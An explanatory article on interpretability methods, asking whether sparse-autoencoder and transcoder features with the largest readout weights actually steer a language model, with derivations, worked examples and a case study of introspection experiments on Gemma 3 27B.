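# Do the features with the largest readout weights steer a language model?

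## Readout weights, feature selection and interventions

A language model turns text into long vectors of numbers, transforms those vectors layer by layer, then scores every token (word or word piece) that could come next. Interpretability researchers try to split the vectors into features, which are directions that ideally each stand for something a person can recognise, such as girls' names or the subject of statistics. Many then want to intervene on a feature, removing it or turning it up to change the model's answer. One dictionary of features can easily hold sixteen thousand entries, so they have to choose which ones to intervene on.

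Choosing the features with the largest readout weights takes little compute. A feature's readout weight measures how closely its direction lines up with the answer's token in the model's final scoring step. The way researchers obtain features does not guarantee that this choice will be a good one. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) gives the general caution that features trained to reconstruct a model's activations need not be causally useful for steering it.

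### The residual stream and the unembedding matrix

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which begin by giving each token a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers that follow as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream. Each attention layer and each MLP layer (a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time) takes a linear projection of the current vector as input and adds its output back to that vector. The residual stream is the running total, so at any depth it equals the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. Attention layers also carry information from one token's stream to another's, so an edit at one position can affect later ones.

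After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to give h and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u_t for every token t in the vocabulary. The dot product h · u_t is that token's logit, its score before conversion into a probability. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the margin h · (u_A − u_B) measures the model's preference between two candidate answers A and B. It is positive when the model prefers A. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect" on the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a".

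The residual stream is a sum and the final multiplication is linear, so if we ignore the normalisation, we can split any logit into contributions from each term in the sum.

### Features and their readout weights

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies such pieces. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite the activation vector x at one layer as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

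a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x ≈ Σ a_i d_i + b_dec

Here a_i is the activation of feature i on this token, d_i is its output direction, and the function σ keeps most activations at exactly zero. According to Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, the encoder side determines when a feature switches on, and the decoder side determines what it then adds to the stream. A feature can be easy to interpret on one side but hard to interpret on the other.

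The reconstruction is never perfect. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the SAE used on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct rebuilt activations with a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals. When careful researchers edit features, they keep the part of the activation that the SAE missed, so that the edit does not also delete it.

A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore give a sparse approximation of the layer's computation, and their output directions describe what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

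In either case the readout weight of feature i for token t is

r_i(t) = d_i · u_t

and for a pair of answers it is r_i(A, B) = d_i · (u_A − u_B). The formula contains no activation and no prompt. It gives the change in the logit, or in the margin, per unit of activation, if the feature's contribution travelled straight to the unembedding matrix with every later layer bypassed.

Multiplying a feature's readout weight r_i(t) by its activation a_i gives its direct logit attribution, a_i × r_i(t), which is easy to confuse with the readout weight itself. Suppose one feature has a readout weight of 0.8 for "True" and an activation of 0.5, while another has a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 30. The first directly contributes 0.4 logits and the second contributes 3, despite its smaller weight. A feature that is off contributes nothing, whatever its weight. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*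 (2026), a study of whether models notice tampering with their own activations, ranks transcoder features by this product, using the difference between the "Yes" and "No" unembedding vectors. This is a different rule from sorting by readout weight alone, though people might loosely describe it as picking the features that write to "Yes".

### The logit lens on feature directions

The practice of reading internal vectors through the unembedding matrix goes back to a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020). Nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's final scoring step to vectors from its intermediate layers and looked at which tokens scored highest. The very early layers often gave nonsense, but from somewhere in the middle onward the top tokens were sensible guesses that moved towards the model's actual prediction. The post's explanation was that each layer computes x + f(x), so vectors tend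 to stay in the same coordinate system unless training pushes them out of it.

This "logit lens" came with a warning that it shows only part of what the vectors contain. In one test, GPT-2 correctly repeated the rare word "plasma" from earlier in the text, but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have carried the information in some other form until then.

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) applied the logit lens to features instead of activations. They multiplied the unembedding matrix by a feature's output direction, which gives the feature's readout weight for every token in the vocabulary, and studied the distributions of these weights in GPT-2 small. Many looked like a bell curve with a few related tokens far out in the tail. For example, one feature's outliers were related to statistics, and another's were girls'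 names, including some missing from Bloom and Lin's own list of names. Some features split the whole vocabulary into two groups, for instance by whether a token begins with a space.

Readout weights are attractive partly because they are easy to compute. One matrix product labels every feature in a dictionary, without a text corpus or a second language model to write descriptions. Feature dashboards (web pages for browsing features) show the top tokens beside the passages that activate the feature most. Ranking features for a particular pair of answers requires only the dot product of each d_i with a single vector.

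Later work has also relied on the labels more than Bloom and Lin did, although the matrix product that generates them does not show what intervening on a feature does. Bloom and Lin cautioned that a feature's direct contribution to the logits does not capture its whole effect, and they left for future work how misleading the direct effect might be. The research group EleutherAI, using the same matrix product to improve automatic explanations, wrote that the top promoted tokens "capture a feature's causal effects". Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, treat a feature's top twenty tokens as "a faithful explanation of the feature's role", although they separately test whether amplifying the feature promotes those tokens.

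Papers compute readout weights differently, which affects comparisons between them. Bloom and Lin use the bare product, whereas Arad and colleagues and Liu and Deng first pass each output direction through the model's final normalisation. Both versions are approximations, because in a real forward pass the model normalises the whole residual stream, not one feature at a time.

### Three families of selection rule

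Selection by readout uses only weights to score each feature, typically by the size of d_i · (u_A − u_B). Ranking by absolute value mixes features that favour A with features that favour B, and the effects of removing both kinds together can cancel out. A similar method replaces the unembedding vectors with the weight vector w of a probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on the model's activations to detect something such as truthfulness. Tiwari and colleagues rank features by |w · d_i| in this way. The resulting score is a probe weight, which measures what the probe picks up, and the model itself never uses w.

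Selection by activation ignores the output direction and looks at when features fire. A typical score is the difference in means:

(mean of a_i on prompts with the behaviour) − (mean of a_i on prompts without it)

Correlations and statistical tests on each feature belong to the same family. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes this family as the usual way practitioners discover features. Different families can select entirely different features. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines features in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct that might distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. Its lists of top features by alignment with a probe and by difference in mean activation share no features. One feature near the top of the activation list has a mean activation of 23.12 on evaluation prompts and 15.88 on deployment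 prompts, and its logit-lens label consists of unused vocabulary tokens.

Selection by effect asks what happens to the output when the feature changes. The direct method is to remove each feature in turn and rerun the model. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why hardly anyone does this for a whole dictionary: even in the tiny Pythia 70M there were nearly 600,000 features to search, each needing its own forward pass. A linear approximation needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them together. Write g for the gradient of the margin with respect to the residual stream at the SAE's layer, that is, the direction in which a small push raises the margin fastest. The estimated effect of setting feature i to zero at one token is then

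−a_i (d_i · g)

Guo and colleagues average this kind of estimate over prompts and call it intervention attribution. Tiwari and colleagues leave out the activation and average the size of d_i · g, which measures sensitivity per unit of activation. Arad and colleagues' output score, which they compute by actually amplifying the feature, also belongs in this family.

If no layers followed the SAE and normalisation did nothing, g would equal u_A − u_B, the difference between the unembedding vectors, and the readout weight would equal the gradient score. Later layers make g depend on the prompt and can turn it well away from that difference. The readout rule assumes that g stays close to it in direction.

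Some rules fit none of these families. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses only decoder weights, as the readout rule does, but does not relate them to the vocabulary. It uses how closely other features cluster around a feature's direction to predict how easily that feature steers the model. Direct logit attribution combines readout and activation.

### Ablation and steering

Both interventions are edits to the residual stream, after which the remaining layers run as normal. Ablating a set S of features replaces h with

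h′ = h − Σ a_i d_i, summed over the features in S

Ablating features sets their activations to zero. Some experimenters instead substitute a reference value c_i, which changes the residual stream by (c_i − a_i) d_i for each feature, where a_i is the feature's original activation and d_i is its decoder vector. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the reference is the feature's activation in an unmodified run, so ablation restores its normal value. The features in that paper come from transcoders, so the edit is applied to the MLP's output.

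Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream, h′ = h + c d_i, often at every token. The strength c has to suit the model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average residual-stream lengths of about 1,577 in its Qwen model, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama, and uses strengths of up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a variant that clamps the feature's activation to a fixed value.

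The size of an ablation depends on how active the feature already is, while the experimenter sets the size of a steering edit. Zeroing a feature that is off does nothing, but steering can switch the same feature on and may have a large effect. A feature can therefore fail one test and pass the other without contradiction.

### The comparison and its outcomes

For a given model, layer, set of prompts and pair of answers, we can rank the features by their readout weight for that pair. The question is then whether ablating the top k features changes the answer more than ablating k matched features.

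The strength of the comparison depends on how the control features are matched. Tiwari and colleagues use random sets of the same size. This controls for the number of features but not for the size of the edit, since most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given token and removing inactive features changes nothing. Liu and Deng make a stricter comparison by pairing each feature with one from the same layer that fires at the same position with matched norm. Because a random set is easy to beat, a readout-ranked set that fails to beat it has moved the answer very little.

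"Change" needs the same care, because experiments in this area measure at least three things under that name.

Liu and Deng record the change in the logit of the token that a feature's readout weights rank first. This outcome is the closest to what the readout weight describes and the easiest to obtain.

An ablation can flip the model's answer, meaning that the margin between the "True" and "False" logits changes sign. Suppose the "True" logit is 12 and the "False" logit is 9. An ablation that lowers only the "True" logit by 2 leaves a margin of 1, so the model still answers "True". Lowering both logits by 4 doesn't change the margin. On another statement, where the margin starts at 0.5, lowering the "True" logit by 2 is enough to flip the answer. Flip rates therefore depend on the margin before the ablation as well as on the features. Tiwari and colleagues count flips of the True–False margin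 and also check what share of outputs are still a valid "True" or "False", because a sign change doesn't show a changed answer if the model outputs neither.

An intervention can also change open-ended text, where each token the model writes affects the ones after it and no single margin summarises the result. Arad and colleagues generate up to twenty tokens from each of fifty prompt openings and count how often a feature's top logit-lens tokens appear. The count can be high even when the text is ruined, since a feature whose top tokens are forms of "hair" makes the model repeat "hair" when pushed too hard. They therefore weigh the count against perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, another language model reads each reply and judges whether it reports an injected thought, which is a less direct measure of the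 change in the logit of "Yes".

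## Why a large readout weight can have a small effect

Ranking features by readout weight works if g, the gradient of the answer margin, points in roughly the same direction as the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors. We can see what this assumption leaves out by writing g in full.

### The direct path and the indirect paths

Suppose an SAE sits at some layer of a model, with n more layers after it. Call the residual stream at the SAE's layer x_0 and the stream after the k-th later layer x_k. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output:

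x_k = x_{k−1} + F_k(x_{k−1})

We assume for now that the final normalisation only divides the stream by a fixed number s. The margin is then x_n · δ / s, where δ = u_A − u_B.

A small change in x_0 gets to x_1 by two routes. The stream carries the change forward as it is, and the change also alters what the next layer computes. Each layer therefore multiplies the change by I + J_k, where I is the identity matrix and J_k is the matrix of derivatives of F_k. Working back from the margin gives

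g = (1/s) (I + J_1)ᵀ (I + J_2)ᵀ … (I + J_n)ᵀ δ

and multiplying out the brackets gives, for feature i,

d_i · g = (1/s) [ d_i · δ + Σ (J_k d_i) · δ + Σ (J_k J_j d_i) · δ + … ]

where the first sum runs over single later layers, the next over pairs of layers with j before k, and so on. The term d_i · δ is the readout weight. It follows the direct path, on which the feature's write travels untouched to the unembedding matrix. Every other term follows an indirect path through at least one later layer. Ten later layers give 2^10 = 1,024 terms, and the readout rule keeps one of them. That one may still be the largest, but the matrices J_k change with the prompt, so the readout weight alone can't show whether it is.

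The direct term exists only at the token where the model gives its answer. A feature that fires on an earlier word in the prompt can affect the answer only through attention. Its readout weight there describes its direct effect on the prediction of the next word in the prompt, but that word is already fixed. Guo and colleagues define zero-ablation as an edit at every position where the feature fires, except the first token. They point out that a probe reading only the final position predicts no change for a feature that never fires there, whatever its real effect.

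The first-order estimate of ablation's effect is −a_i (d_i · g). If the SAE comes after the last layer, n is zero and all the sums vanish, which leaves −a_i r_i(A, B) / s. This is direct logit attribution apart from the sign and scale, so gradient attribution agrees with it after the last layer if the final normalisation stays fixed.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, applies the direct formula to single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. Each part's contribution to a token's logit is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with γ ⊙ (u_t − ū) / ρ. Here γ is the final normalisation's learned gain for each coordinate, ρ is the length of the final residual stream, and ū is the average unembedding vector. If removing a part changed nothing else, the logit would fall by exactly that contribution. In a twelve-layer model that Oskin trained with the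 GPT-2 small design, removing the top 4, 16 or 64 parts lowered the logit by only 42, 50 and 47% of the predicted amount. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair by the remaining parts.

A gradient taken through the whole model includes every path. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) isolates direct effects because they give the clearest picture of a part's role in the network's algorithm. It controls which paths the gradient can take on the backward pass, then multiplies the resulting sensitivity by the source's activation. Someone choosing a feature to ablate needs to include every path, because the model's answer depends on all of them together.

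The derivation is exact only for very small edits, and zeroing a strong feature may not be a small edit. Guo and colleagues found that the gradient still predicted the sign of the change correctly in 91 to 97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a model scores "Yes" 1.5 higher than "No", and we are considering three features for removal. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set s to 1 and hold the final normalisation fixed.

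| Feature | Readout weight | Activation | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Margin after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | −0.3 |

Feature A has a large readout weight towards "Yes" but barely activates, so removing it reduces support for "Yes" by 0.2. Feature B has a modest readout weight but a high activation, which gives it a direct effect of 1.2, and its effect through later layers adds another 0.5 in favour of "Yes".

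C writes nothing along the Yes–No direction, but it lowers a later feature, D, by 0.5 for each unit of C's activation. At activation 3, C lowers D by 1.5. D has a readout weight of −1.2, so it pushes the margin towards "No". Removing C raises D by 1.5 and changes the margin by 1.5 × −1.2 = −1.8.

The readout rule ranks A first, and A is the only one of the three whose removal does not flip the answer.

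Direct logit attribution would rank B first, which is a good choice here, but it would give C a score of zero. Gradient attribution gives 1.8 for C, 1.7 for B and 0.2 for A. Leaving the activation out of the gradient score, as Tiwari and colleagues do, repeats the original mistake of ranking A first, because the sensitivities per unit are 2.0 for A, 0.6 for C and 0.425 for B. Ablating A has little effect because its activation is so small.

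With the same numbers, A is the most effective feature for steering. If the three directions have equal length and the effects stay linear, subtracting 0.8 units of A's direction lowers the margin by 1.6 and flips the answer. The same flip takes more than 2.5 units of C or about 3.5 of B. A's large readout weight reflects what would happen if the feature were much more active than it is.

The example also assumes that D stays active throughout. Suppose instead that D's input, before the cut-off that keeps inactive features at zero, is −0.5 while C is on. D is then off, and a tiny change in C would not switch it on, so the gradient with respect to C is zero. Removing C raises the input to 1.0 and switches D on, which lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.3, a drop that only running the ablation would reveal.

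### Features that hardly fire

The problem with A is the easiest to fix, because recording activations takes little compute. Oskin estimates that the predictions a component drives depend about equally on its weights and on when it fires. Reading the output vector alone narrowed the candidate tokens to about a seventh of the vocabulary.

High activation doesn't guarantee a specific effect on the target token either. Oskin compared ways of ranking components by measuring the specificity of their removal, which is the fall in the target token's logit divided by the average change across the rest of the vocabulary. With 64 components removed, ranking by signed contribution gave a specificity of 5.5 and ranking by activation gave 2.7, because removing strongly active components also changed the logits of other tokens across the vocabulary. Ranking by the absolute size of the contribution gave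 3.2, because that list includes components that lower the target's logit, and removing those can raise it.

### Writes that later layers use or erase

Each indirect term can add to the direct term or cancel it. Suppose a later layer writes −0.9 d_i for each unit of d_i it reads. The indirect term is then −0.9 times the readout weight, so the total effect is only a tenth of the direct effect, even though the feature's logit-lens label doesn't change.

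Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some parts of a transformer clear space in the residual stream by deleting what earlier parts wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found early evidence of this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. They measured how much of the output of L0H2, an attention head in the first layer, remained in the stream at each depth, on a scale where 1 means all of it. The value stayed near 1 through the first two layers and fell close to 0 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and at the median they removed 90.7% of its output.

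Janiak and colleagues tested whether these heads were responding to L0H2 by subtracting its output from the input that determines what each head writes, while leaving the residual stream unchanged. The share of L0H2's output that remained after the third layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on these heads reading L0H2's output.

Direct logit attribution counts what a head writes and what later heads erase as separate contributions, which are often large and opposite in sign. Across 30 text samples, L0H2's contribution to the gap between the model's top two tokens correlated at −0.70 with the contribution of the erasing heads. The fitted slope implies that the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what L0H2 appeared to add.

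Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts to exploit the problem. The model continues one of them, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", with "bottom", 1.07 logits ahead of "top". L0H2 gets a high attribution score for favouring "bottom". When the researchers fed L0H2 unrelated text 300 times, its score stayed about the same, whereas the scores of four other high-scoring heads changed sharply. This test shows that L0H2's push doesn't depend on the prompt, but a constant push could still help to decide an answer. The erasure measurement is better evidence that most of the push doesn't reach the output, but it covers only one head in one very small model.

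Later work on larger models finds layers whose output opposes the stream they add to, though it does not trace single writes in this way. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school maths problems. The similarity was positive for a short stretch near the start, then negative for most of the first half of the network, which they interpret as layers erasing what was in the stream. Around the middle it became positive again, as layers began to strengthen what was there. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same switch at a similar relative depth across model sizes. Csordás and colleagues caution that models probably pack many overlapping features into the stream, so a negative cosine does not necessarily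 mean that a particular feature has been erased.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) used the weights of twelve models to compare the direction each MLP neuron detects with the direction it writes. A "depletion" neuron subtracts the direction it detects. The typical neuron strengthened its input direction in the early and middle layers and leaned towards depletion in the late ones, which is nearly the reverse of the order that Csordás and colleagues report. Csordás and colleagues measured whole layers, including attention, on real inputs, whereas Gerstner and Schütze analyzed single neurons regardless of whether they fire. Both studies found that components that write against existing content are common, but they don't settle at which depth a feature's write is most at risk.

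Oskin tested survival more directly by adding new writes to the twelve-layer model and measuring how much of their direction remained at the end. A write made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, and one in the last third kept up to eight tenths, though preservation fell again at the very top layer. The result comes from one small model, but it fits the derivation, since a later SAE leaves fewer indirect terms.

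A write can also lose its original direction because later layers use it. Oskin tested whether a component in the middle of the network passes something useful to the component that reads it. Scoring the writer through the unembedding matrix and the reader in its own layer's coordinates gave a correlation of −0.02. Scoring both in the reader's coordinates gave a correlation of 0.28, and these links beat a random control of the same size in 76% of cases. A logit-lens label on a mid-network feature may not describe what the feature passes to later layers.

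### Pushes that both answers share

A feature's whole write can reach the logits with little or no effect on the preference between two answers, because that preference depends only on the difference between their logits. If a feature has a readout weight of 2.0 for "Yes" and 1.9 for "No", its weight for the difference is 0.1.

Ranking by the pair's difference avoids this mistake, whereas ranking by the weight for "Yes" alone invites it.

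Some model components move the logits of many tokens together. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency in text. They identified several in the last layer of Pythia 410M. Such a neuron would move the logits of two equally common answers by about the same amount, so ablating it would barely change the margin between them.

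### The final normalisation and confidence neurons

So far s has been constant. In a real model s depends on the size of the residual stream, so removing something from the stream usually makes s smaller and enlarges everything that remains.

This affects measurements of a single logit most. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used two methods to calculate each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small. One method subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculated the normalisation scale, while the other, direct logit attribution, kept the original scale. On 1,000 text sequences, the results differed by 49% of the average effect size. The difference fell to zero after they replaced the model's normalisation layers with fixed scaling and briefly retrained it.

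Using a margin should remove some of that error. If the normalisation has no bias term, changing s multiplies both answers' logits by the same factor, so it can change the margin's size but not its sign. Oskin recommends the margin for this reason. In one of the models Oskin tested, the raw fall in the target's logit and the fall in the margin had opposite signs in up to 45% of cases. In Oskin's own model, the figure was 3% for a typical number of removed components.

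The normalisation also changes the gradient. Because it cancels the stream's length, the logits depend only on the stream's direction, and a write that merely lengthens the stream has no first-order effect. If x̂ is the stream scaled to length one, the direct part of the gradient becomes

(1/s) [ δ − (δ · x̂) x̂ ]

In a video classifier, *READ* (2026) found that the part removed was 32 to 44% of the readout direction for a single class. This part is likely to be smaller for two close answers, because δ · x̂ is proportional to the margin between them and is zero when they tie. *READ* also warns against using one gradient for large changes. Each block of its model changes the stream by a median of 23.8% of the stream's length, and the first block changes it by 97%, so the method averages the gradient along each block's change.

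Some neurons appear to work mainly by changing s. Researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer, now called "entropy neurons" or "confidence neurons", that have large output weights but almost no preference among tokens. This looked wasteful, since training penalises large weights. Stolfo and colleagues explained them in 2024. Of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, about a dozen have almost no effect on any logit through the unembedding matrix, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident, usually without changing its top answer.

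Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the same layer. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation react and once holding its scale fixed. The two versions changed the model's loss by about the same amount for the random neurons, but by substantially different amounts for the entropy neurons. For some entropy neurons, only a small fraction of the effect remained when the scale was fixed. One of the six was especially active when text repeated itself, and capping its activation at its earlier average reduced the entropy (spread) of the model's predictions by up to 70%.

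Baroni and colleagues later confirmed the mechanism by removing the normalisation from GPT-2 Medium. They found the same three confidence neurons before and after the removal. Ablating them worsened the original model's predictions but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Retraining may account for part of this change, since retraining alone weakened the neurons' effect in a control model, but only removing the normalisation eliminated it completely.

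Newer models have similar neurons, with some differences. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) selected twelve in Phi-1.5 and also found some in Llama-3-8B, where they had smaller output weights than other neurons, whereas in GPT-2 they had larger ones. Large weights therefore don't reliably identify entropy neurons. The experiments that held the normalisation fixed or removed it covered models of up to seven billion parameters.

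If a readout ranking misses these neurons, it matters little for flipping "Yes" to "No", because rescaling the margin between the two answers does not change which one scores higher. It would be a serious omission for changing how confident the model is. These cases are all neurons, and none of the experiments tests whether SAE features behave the same way.

### Effects that pass through another feature

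In the worked example, C changes the answer only by suppressing D. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports similar suppression involving what it calls gate features in Gemma 3. A feature can also act through attention. Liu and Deng multiply a feature's output direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads. The query result shows how the feature changes which positions its token attends to, and the key result shows how it changes the attention that token receives from later positions. A feature can have either effect without aligning with any token in the vocabulary, so its readout weights may all be small.

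Oskin deliberately built such a route by installing an extra unit two layers below a neuron that the model had learned. The unit could drive that neuron, and 86% of the unit's effect passed through the neuron. A random direction with no meaning in the vocabulary could carry the signal between two installed units.

It is less clear how often models settle an answer by suppression. Oskin collected pairs of positions with the same last four tokens but different confident predictions, and looked for components dedicated to suppressing the losing token, but none stood out. In at least 95% of pairs, the net contribution to the losing token was still positive, and it lost because the components promoting the winning token were more strongly active. Removing eight of those promoting components changed the prediction in 30 to 72% of pairs, depending on the model, while removing eight components that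 pushed against the losing token made it the prediction in 8 to 26%. But the search covered only components that write against a token directly, so it would have missed C, which never writes against "No".

Direct scores also differ from measured effects in recent models. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, scored attention heads by how strongly they write towards the correct answer's unembedding vector when they read the relevant passage in a long text. The score includes how strongly each head attends, so it is closer to direct logit attribution than to a bare readout weight. The top-scoring heads had a large effect as a group. Ablating the top 50 in Qwen3-8B reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000, while ablating random heads made little difference. But the score was much less accurate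 at ranking individual heads. Only two of its top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten by causal patching, which measures the effect of swapping a head's activations between runs.

Gema and colleagues also ablated heads that write strongly towards the answer while attending to irrelevant parts of the text. Performance stayed near the baseline, as it did when they ablated random heads. Their ablation replaces only a head's query, which determines where the head attends, so the head still produces output. If that output favours the answer by much the same amount wherever the head attends, the ablation changes little. The result shows that retrieval does not depend on where these heads attend, but removing their output would better test whether retrieval depends on the heads themselves.

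## Ablating the features that promote "Yes" in Gemma 3 27B

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026), Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the features that most strongly promote an answer control it. They ranked features of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weights model from Google, by how much each contributes to "Yes" over "No". Ablating the strongest promoters of "Yes" made no meaningful difference to how often the model claimed to detect tampering, but ablating the strongest promoters of "No" made a large difference.

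*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the result for the "Yes" features in a short appendix, and an online summary by the same researchers mentions it in a footnote. The researchers were not mainly interested in selection rules.

### The injected-thought task

Jack Lindsey introduced the task in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The experimenter adds a vector for a concept such as bread to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt that never mentions it. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials. It ends with the question "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

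Macar and colleagues made the vector for bread by recording the residual stream at the last token of "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average over 100 unrelated words. They added four times this vector at layer 37 of 62, because that layer and strength gave the highest rate of replies that both reported the injection and named the concept. They ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies, counting only coherent claims to have noticed an injected thought.

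Gemma made that claim in 38.2% of trials with an injection and in none without one. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time, including garlic every time, and never detected 63 others, including silk.

It is less puzzling that the model can name the concept than that it answers "Yes", since adding a bread vector in a late layer fairly directly makes the token "bread" more likely. Bread has no such connection with "Yes", so the model has to turn an unusual internal state into an affirmative answer. Lindsey makes the same distinction and suggests that some mechanism may respond when activations differ from what the context would normally produce.

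Macar and colleagues checked whether the injected vectors affected detection by directly promoting particular output tokens. They multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix and recorded the highest score it gave to any token. This score was nearly uncorrelated with the detection rate (rank correlation 0.087). Rotating the vectors of poorly detected concepts towards the nearest unembedding vectors did not make the model detect those concepts more often.

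They also took pairs of well-detected concepts, A and B, and injected A − B in some trials and B − A in others. If the injection only gave a fixed linear push towards "Yes", reversing the vector would reverse the push, so at most one of the two vectors could trigger detection. Both vectors triggered detection in 23.3% of the 1,000 pairs tested.

### Ranking and editing the features

The features came from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma models. Each transcoder has about 262,000 features, and the researchers studied the 24 layers after the injection, for a total of more than six million candidates. They scored each feature by its direct logit attribution for the margin between "Yes" and "No". They measured activations at the last token of the prompt because it has a direct path to the first word of the answer.

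The 200 features with the most positive scores are the strongest direct promoters of "Yes". Macar and colleagues called the 200 with the most negative scores gate candidates because they suspected that these features suppress reports of detection.

In their ablations, the researchers injected a concept and reset a feature to its activation on the same prompt without the injection. This tests whether detection depends on the change that the injection causes in the feature. For patching, they ran the model without an injection and set the feature to its activation from a run that had one. This tests whether the change in the feature is enough to make the model claim a detection. They edited progressively more features from the top of each list, using 100 randomly chosen concepts and 10 trials for each.

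Ablating the "Yes" features did not meaningfully change the detection rate, even when the researchers ablated all 200. Patching them into runs without an injection produced almost no claims of detection.

By contrast, ablating fewer than 200 of the gate features, which are spread over layers 45 to 61, reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Patching them into runs without an injection made the model falsely claim to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Replacing the entire output of the most influential single MLP layer, layer 45, with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection less, from 39.0% to 24.2%.

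No one would have predicted the difference from the descriptions of the features. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, fires in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO". Another, in layer 50, fires before "no" in stock phrases such as "to no avail". Several of the "Yes" features fire on expressions of surprise and other emphatic phrases in informal writing. These look like reasonable candidates because some of Gemma's successful replies begin this way. For example, the reply for chocolate opens with "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes." Such features might affect the tone of a reply more than its verdict, and the judge recorded only the verdict.

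### Why ablating a "No" feature makes "No" more likely

Ablating the gate features, which promote "No", produced fewer "Yes" answers because these ablations reset the gates to their values from the run without an injection instead of removing them. A gate is most active when there is no injection, and an injection turns it down. The ablation therefore turns the gate back up, which restores its push towards "No".

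The invented numbers below illustrate how much the choice of reference value matters. The last two columns include only direct effects, with the final normalisation held fixed.

| Feature | Yes–No readout weight | Activation without injection | Activation with injection | Attribution with injection | Margin change if restored | Margin change if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | −0.01 | 300 | 100 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
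| "Yes" feature that responds to injection | 0.02 | 0 | 200 | +4 | −4 | −4 |
| "Yes" feature that is always on | 0.02 | 200 | 200 | +4 | 0 | −4 |

Restoring the gate lowers the margin by 2, while zeroing it would raise the margin by 1. Someone who read only that ablating "No" features reduced detection could easily be wrong about the effect of zeroing them.

The table also shows a weakness in the test of the "Yes" features. The score is the readout weight times the feature's activation, but the ablation changes the margin by the readout weight times the change in activation. A "Yes" feature that is equally active without an injection can therefore rank at the top even though neither intervention changes it. Any such features among the 200 would contribute to a null result without showing whether they support the answer "Yes".

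This probably does not explain the whole result. Macar and colleagues conclude that injection does activate the emphatic features, so ablating them did remove a direct push towards "Yes". Ranking the features by readout weight times the change in activation would have been a fairer test of the readout approach, because that selects the features whose direct contribution the ablation changes most.

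### How evidence carriers suppress the gates

Plotted against injection strength, a gate's activation forms an upside-down V, peaking at zero and falling whether the experimenter adds or subtracts the concept vector. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) later uses this profile as a guide to look for attention heads in fine-tuned models that respond selectively to injections of either sign.

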